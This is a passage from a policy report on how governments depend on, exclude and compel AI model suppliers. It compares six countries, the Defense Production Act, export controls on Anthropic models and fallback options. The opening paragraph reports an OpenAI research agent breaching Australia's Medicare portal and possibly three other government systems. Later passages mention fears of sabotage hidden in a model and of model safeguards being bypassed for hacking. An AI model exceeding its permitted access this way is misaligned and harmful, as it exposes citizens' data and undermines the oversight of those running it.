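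The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations and complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, reports that he said the company had taken "way too long". The dates support his complaint, since 83 of the roughly 92 days between the breach and the news reaching his office had passed before OpenAI sent its email. The Australian government took the other nine, however, and a public tip line was a poor channel for either side to rely on. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, adds that the agent might have compromised three other government systems.

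Stricter procurement would not have prevented any of this. OpenAI wasn't supplying the portal, so no buyer had assessed the company and no contract required it to report a fault. The agent was a research version that no customer could have tested. Better security on the portal would have helped, as would a legal duty on developers to report such incidents quickly.

The Australian government has chosen to regulate AI developers, but none of its announced measures changes how departments choose suppliers or bars OpenAI from government work. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and mandatory safety rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia to create AI safety regulator, mandatory safety rules* (2026). Officials were still writing the legislation, which is planned for 2027,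 and no new law was in force by early December 2026.

### Canada

Canada has a domestic supplier, Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses and governments and can install them on a customer's own servers. In December 2024 the federal government committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere buy computing power, as part of a C$2 billion programme. Cohere planned to use the money at a new data centre in Ontario run by CoreWeave, an American company, so part of the grant would pay for American services. The 2025 budget added about C$926 million over five years for public AI infrastructure.

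Canada signed its own memorandum with Cohere in August 2025 to look for uses of the company's models in government. Like Britain's, it included no purchase order. Civil servants already had CANChat, an internal chatbot built by the government's IT agency.

Canada has no close equivalent of Britain's national security debarment list. Its cyber security agency checks suppliers' ownership and technical weaknesses before sensitive IT purchases, and the government can invoke a national security exception to its trade agreements to restrict who can bid. The exception works well for a single contract, but it doesn't remove a model that other departments already use.

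### Japan

Since April 2019, Japanese ministries have had to consult the government's cyber security office before important IT purchases. Japan introduced the rule amid concern over Huawei and ZTE, and suppliers understood that it was aimed at those companies, although it doesn't name them. A 2022 law also lets ministers examine important equipment before operators of critical infrastructure install it. Guidelines on generative AI from May 2025 require each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer and to check suppliers and high-risk uses.

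Japan's Digital Agency, which runs government IT, built Gennai, a platform that gives civil servants access to language models. The agency announced a partnership with OpenAI in October 2025. It has also added a translation model from the Japanese developer Preferred Networks and invited other Japanese companies to offer their own models. The government plans to spend more than ¥10 trillion on AI and chips by fiscal 2030, though much of that will go to chip factories.

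Some of the domestic models are built on foreign ones. Fujitsu built its Takane model from one by the Canadian company Cohere, and sells it to Japanese institutions that want to keep their data at home. A ministry that chose Takane would control hosting but still depend on Cohere's training.

### South Korea

South Korea has come closest of the six to running its government on domestic models. It committed about ₩530 billion to the contest for a national foundation model. In November 2025 it began testing a government-wide AI platform that uses services from Naver and Samsung SDS. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, worked with Naver on a system that runs inside the bank's closed network.

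South Korea excludes suppliers mainly through technical certification. The intelligence service checks the security of products for government networks, and cloud companies need a certificate that has three levels. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have obtained the lowest, which covers systems without sensitive data. The higher levels have required a degree of separation from commercial systems, which global cloud companies find hard to provide. South Korea can therefore keep American online services out of sensitive work without calling any American company a risk. The policy does little about chips, since the country's AI plans depend on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia processors.

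### India

Since July 2020, India has required bidders from countries that share a land border with it to register and obtain political and security clearance. In practice the rule is aimed at China, and in early 2026 officials were considering relaxing it. The rule applies to the bidder, so it would more easily restrict a Chinese developer selling directly than an Indian company offering a product built on the Chinese model Qwen.

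India's government approved about ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion) for its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. Much of the money subsidises computing power for Indian developers. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, was the first developer the government chose to build a national language model. Sarvam had based an earlier model on one from Mistral, but in February 2026 it released two that it had trained from scratch. The agency behind Aadhaar, the national identity system, had already agreed in March 2025 to use Sarvam's technology for voice services and fraud alerts, on servers with no outside connection. Aadhaar covers more than a billion people, so this is a substantial use, though it requires good speech recognition in Indian languages more than frontier reasoning.

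### The six compared

None of the six is publicly known to have demanded "any lawful use" terms like the Pentagon's. Their contracts with model suppliers are mostly unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which usage policies still apply. The supplier's home country can also affect which policies apply. Meta's exception for military use of Llama, for example, has covered Britain, Canada and Australia since 2024 and Japan and South Korea since 2025, but not India. The last column of the table therefore shows the limits governments have set for themselves.

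| Country | Exclusion power | Home supplier | Reliance on American models | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Exclusion, termination and debarment by law; secret orders proposed | No independent frontier developer; Google DeepMind is American-owned | Heavy | Defence policy requires human involvement suited to the context |
| Canada | Supply chain checks; national security exception for single purchases | Cohere | Considerable, including data centres | Impact assessments for automated decisions, with national security systems exempt |
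| Australia | Binding security directions; hosting certification | No frontier developer | Heavy, largely through American clouds | Civilian AI policy exempts defence and intelligence; safety law planned for 2027 |
| Japan | Security consultation before purchases; screening of infrastructure equipment | Preferred Networks, NTT, Fujitsu and others | Considerable, with domestic models as a supplement | Defence policy rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons |
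| South Korea | Security checks by the intelligence service; cloud certification | Naver, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and others | Lower in sensitive government systems; heavy for chips | AI law exempts systems used only for defence or national security |
| India | Registration and clearance for bidders from neighbouring countries | Sarvam AI, BharatGen and others | Mixed; domestic models for some public services | Defence ministry framework for assessing trustworthy AI; no general AI law |

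## What can governments do when they cannot do without a supplier?

Most countries that buy American models could not replace them quickly, and neither could some American agencies. A government in that position needs to keep the model available, even if it distrusts the developer. It can compel or regulate a domestic supplier but has much less power over a foreign one, so it has to prepare for losing a foreign model.

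### How the Defense Production Act works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains which of the act's powers might apply to an AI developer.

A priority order requires a company to serve the government before its other customers. Under such an order, an AI developer would process the Pentagon's requests first, but the Pentagon would get the same model as everyone else. Agencies regularly use these orders for defence purchases, including software, and Anthropic and the Pentagon did not disagree over this power.

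The allocation power is much broader. Together with a related power to make companies accept contracts, it lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. According to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, later presidents have barely used it, so its limits are largely untested.

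The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power in a since-rescinded order that made developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Another part of the act provides loans, purchases and subsidies to increase production. These might help if a developer lacked computing power, but not if it objected to the contract.

### Could the government override a usage policy?

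If the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its two contractual limits, the outcome would have depended on whether Claude without those limits counted as the same product on different terms or as a new product. The government could have argued that the weights were identical and only the contract had changed. Anthropic could have replied that the limits were part of the service and that it sold Claude to no one without them.

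Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. A priority order would have been a weaker basis, because the regulations let a company refuse a buyer who won't accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

The federal court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit", which suggests that removing it would leave the product unchanged. This helped Anthropic fight the designation but would have hurt it here.

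An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations normally let companies reject orders for items they do not supply. The government could reply that the act defines services to include developing critical technology. But courts have recently been sceptical when officials claim vast powers under unclear statutes, and Baker argues that Congress would have to state clearly that companies must make things they do not ordinarily make.

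The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The Pentagon would start from a stronger position because the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, whereas the FBI relied on an old law that only fills gaps in court procedure. Forced retraining also raises a free speech problem, because no court has settled whether a developer's training decisions are editorial choices like a newspaper's. Joel Dodge, a lawyer quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, said that either demand would be "without precedent" in the history of the act.

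The government might also have had trouble showing need. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controls on a material's general distribution, so an order to a single company might not need them. If it did, Hegseth had already weakened the government's case by telling Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from".

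A company that ignores such an order risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein therefore expects Anthropic would have complied under protest and asked a court for an urgent ruling to block the order. He also notes that the threat could succeed without a legal victory if it frightened the company into agreeing. Anthropic did not agree, and by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of designation, Lawfare reported.

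Most of the act's powers are temporary and were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president has signed the law, so the powers should end on that date unless Congress extends them again. When they lapsed in autumn 2025, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority status, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, but they could arguably still place priority orders under some existing contracts.

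A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and narrow the priority power. The president could use it only to address a declared national emergency or natural disaster, or a public health emergency. A dispute over contract terms would not obviously qualify, but presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely, so the restriction may be weaker than it looks.

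### Needed and untrusted

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that Anthropic could be a danger to the Pentagon or essential to it, but "it cannot be both". It suspected that the administration believed neither claim and was only negotiating. The federal court for the Northern District of California also treated the threat to force Anthropic to supply the Pentagon as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

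The think tank is too quick to rule out both compelling a company to supply the government and later excluding it, since a government can depend on a company it distrusts. The Pentagon could have argued that it needed Claude for the six months it would take to replace it, and wanted to exclude Anthropic after that. An order compelling supply for a fixed transition period, followed by exclusion, would have been consistent.

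Hegseth's threat was different, because he presented the two measures as alternatives and would have kept Claude indefinitely if Anthropic gave in. Compulsion is also a poor response to a fear of sabotage. If the Pentagon thought Anthropic might hide something in a new version, forcing its staff to train one would increase the danger. Compulsion makes more sense if the government fears that the supplier will withdraw, since an unwilling supplier can still keep an existing model running. So a government can need a supplier it does not trust, but it has to be clear about what it does not trust the supplier to do.

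### Duties for critical suppliers

Financial regulators take a milder approach to companies that financial firms depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology contracts and have an exit plan for services that support important functions. European supervisors can also designate a technology company as critical after considering how many financial firms use it and how hard it would be to replace.

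Supervisors can inspect a critical supplier, demand information and recommend changes. If the supplier does not cooperate with their investigations, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. As a last resort, national authorities can tell a bank to stop using the supplier. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Google's and Microsoft's models are therefore covered only when banks get them as part of a designated company's services.

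In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" to the financial sector. The company must then test how it would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents and show regulators how it manages its own suppliers. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any company. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged ministers to designate the main AI and cloud companies. The Treasury does not appear to have designated any AI developer since.

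Neither regime requires a company to keep supplying a customer, and neither covers armies or intelligence services. They are useful mainly because they make both sides plan for failure. A defence ministry could copy the exit plan without a new law by writing down which model would replace the current one and practising the switch.

### The White House Accord

The US government has obtained some similar promises by agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

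The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

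An outside auditor could help a government by examining things that no acceptance test reveals, such as who inside the company can alter the weights. But a company can meet the December deadline just by hiring an auditor, since there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a date breaks no law. The listed commitments also don't include a promise to keep supplying the government. Amazon and Microsoft, which host models for many agencies, have not signed.

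The accord also shows that parts of the government treat the same supplier differently. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memorandum against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed these dates with the company while the Pentagon's exclusion was still in force.

### Bans on Chinese customers

A government that relies on a foreign developer has none of these powers over it. Chinese customers experienced this in July 2024, when OpenAI began blocking requests to its programming interface from China and other countries where it does not offer its service. Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to some business customers in China through its own cloud, so the ban's effect depended on how customers accessed the models.

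In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries such as China, wherever the customer operates. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access even if all its staff and servers were in Singapore. Anthropic argued that China could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. Governments apply essentially the same ownership test to their suppliers.

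Some users get around the bans, as the Chinese developers' heavy use of Claude in 2026 showed. But a ministry could hardly run an official service on access that the supplier is trying to cut off, so it has to plan as if it had no access.

### Export rules on weights

Developers chose those bans themselves, but the US government can also restrict foreign customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models. It exempted published weights and, for the most part, companies based in 18 close allies.

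In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government stopped enforcing the rule and did not replace it with a general rule on model weights. For the next year, foreign governments had little reason to expect an export ban on American models.

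On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos is a restricted model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable is a related model for general customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered every country, foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody.

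The order apparently did not target allied governments. According to press reports, another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also present in other models. A ministry in Canada or Japan that used Fable 5 still lost access to it, but could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover.

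Commerce often sends private letters of this kind to chip makers about particular customers in China, but it had never sent one this broad. Its legal grounds were an interim power over emerging technologies and a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the second, given what the models can do, but no precedent for applying it to all foreigners.

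The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

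On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful. Lutnick explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A foreign ministry that regained access to its model that day would have good reason to ask what, if anything, had changed in it.

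### Who could use Mythos

Mythos is the best example so far of a model that governments wanted but could not simply buy. Anthropic withheld it from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws, and offered an early version to selected organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access, or was seeking it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April | Selected companies; Britain's AI Security Institute | Defensive security work; the institute tested the model's hacking abilities |
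| Early May | US civilian agencies | White House drafting guidance to get around the Pentagon's designation |
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Licence required for foreign persons, so Anthropic disabled it |
| 26 June | US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure | Government-approved partners, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | Export restriction ended | Anthropic could again choose its customers |
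| August | US government, in talks | Possible collaboration in "sensitive contexts" |

According to press reports in April, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was also using the model despite the designation. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes the view that other agencies wanted exceptions because they did not want to suffer for "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon". There appears to be no complete public list of the governments that have used Mythos. Britain's access was for testing, which is much narrower than permission to run the model across its departments.

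A shortage of computing capacity may also have limited access to Mythos. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to offer the model to more companies on the grounds that there was not enough capacity. Anthropic denied that capacity was a constraint. If the report was right, the US government was informally protecting its own access, as a priority order would do, and foreign governments would have to wait until its needs were met.

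OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities by 5 May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A government without Mythos might have needed to wait only a few weeks for a rival, if Washington let the rival sell to it. Mayer Brown reports that in late June another American developer, which it does not name, released its new models first to a small group of partners at Washington's request and gave officials the partners' names.

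### Four ways to prepare

A government can reduce its dependence in four main ways.

| Remedy | Cost | Capability lost | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | A second contract, security approval and regular testing | Little, if the rival is about as good | Days if everything is ready; perhaps months if not |
| Escrowed weights | Whatever the developer demands, plus hardware that may sit idle | None at first, then more as newer versions appear | Days or weeks with hardware ready |
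| Open-weight fallback | Hardware and staff; the weights are usually free | Noticeable on difficult work | Days if already installed |
| Sovereign model | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars or more for each generation | Depends on the budget; often large | None if already in use; a year or more to build |

Buying from several suppliers is the easiest of these options. It protects well against a bankruptcy or a contract dispute, but less well against an export ban if all the suppliers are American. Adding a company from another country, such as Mistral or Cohere, makes the suppliers more independent of one another, though the government may have to accept a weaker model.

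Escrow is common in the software business. A neutral company holds a copy of a program's source code and gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing support. In principle, an AI developer could do the same with its model weights and the software needed to run them. But the weights are among its most valuable assets, and the escrow company would be an attractive target for thieves. No frontier developer is publicly known to have made such an arrangement with a foreign government.

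Export controls also make escrow harder for foreign governments. The US government can block the release of weights held in the United States when a foreign government most needs them, and depositing the weights abroad may require an export licence. Escrow therefore suits American agencies better than allied ones. An agency that already runs a model on a disconnected network has most of the benefit of escrow.

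Open weights remove the risk that a supplier will withdraw a model, as Grogan argues, but only for models a government already has. The government also needs the hardware to run them, and if it bans Chinese models, it has fewer strong open-weight models to choose from.

A sovereign model gives a state the most control over training and future versions. However, the state still depends on foreign chips and must keep paying for new versions, or its model will soon be out of date.

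### A worked example

A ministry in an allied country that did all its AI work with Fable 5 would have lost access when the order arrived on 12 June and regained it on 30 June. The interruption would have cut off its AI work for 18 days, or for less time if it could switch to another model sooner.

Suppose the ministry has made no preparations and needs 180 days to switch, the time the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. It loses all 18 days of the interruption, because Fable comes back long before the replacement is ready. If it has a tested alternative and can switch in three days, it loses only three, a saving of 15 days. If the ban had been permanent, as it is in practice for Chinese customers, the unprepared ministry would have lost 180 days and the prepared one still only three, a saving of 177. Most of the value of a fallback therefore comes from rare, long interruptions.

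The three-day figure is an assumption. The 180-day deadline applied to a huge department and its contractors, so a small ministry could probably move faster, but even 60 days would be much longer than the June interruption.

If the alternative is an open-weight model, the ministry also loses some quality. CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek suggests that the usual model would complete at least 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the fallback. At exactly 20%, a ministry whose usual model completes 60 tasks in a hundred would complete 50 with the fallback. It could easily tolerate that for 18 days. Over several years, ten more failures in every hundred would matter a lot to a team that searches government networks for flaws.

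A sovereign model would have avoided the interruption entirely, but it would have cost far more. Grogan cites Amodei's statement that training a frontier model cost about $100 million in 2024, and an academic estimate that such costs were growing about 2.4 times a year. If that growth continued, one training run would cost $100 million × 2.4², or $576 million, in 2026. A state that trained a new frontier model every year would then spend about $5.3 billion from 2026 to 2028, about four times the entire IndiaAI Mission budget of roughly $1.25 billion.

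These figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Amodei expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. DeepSeek reported a training cost of under $6 million, but that covers only a final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. Grogan therefore goes too far in taking it as proof that frontier developers were spending far more than they needed to. Still, it suggests that a state willing to stay somewhat behind the frontier could pay much less than $576 million.

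The $576 million comes to $32 million for each of the 18 days of the June interruption. No ministry would pay that to avoid using a weaker model for that long. The expense is easier to justify if the government fears a permanent cutoff, needs a model whose training it has supervised, or wants the industry for its own sake. For the ministry in the example, a tested open-weight model on its own servers would have been enough.
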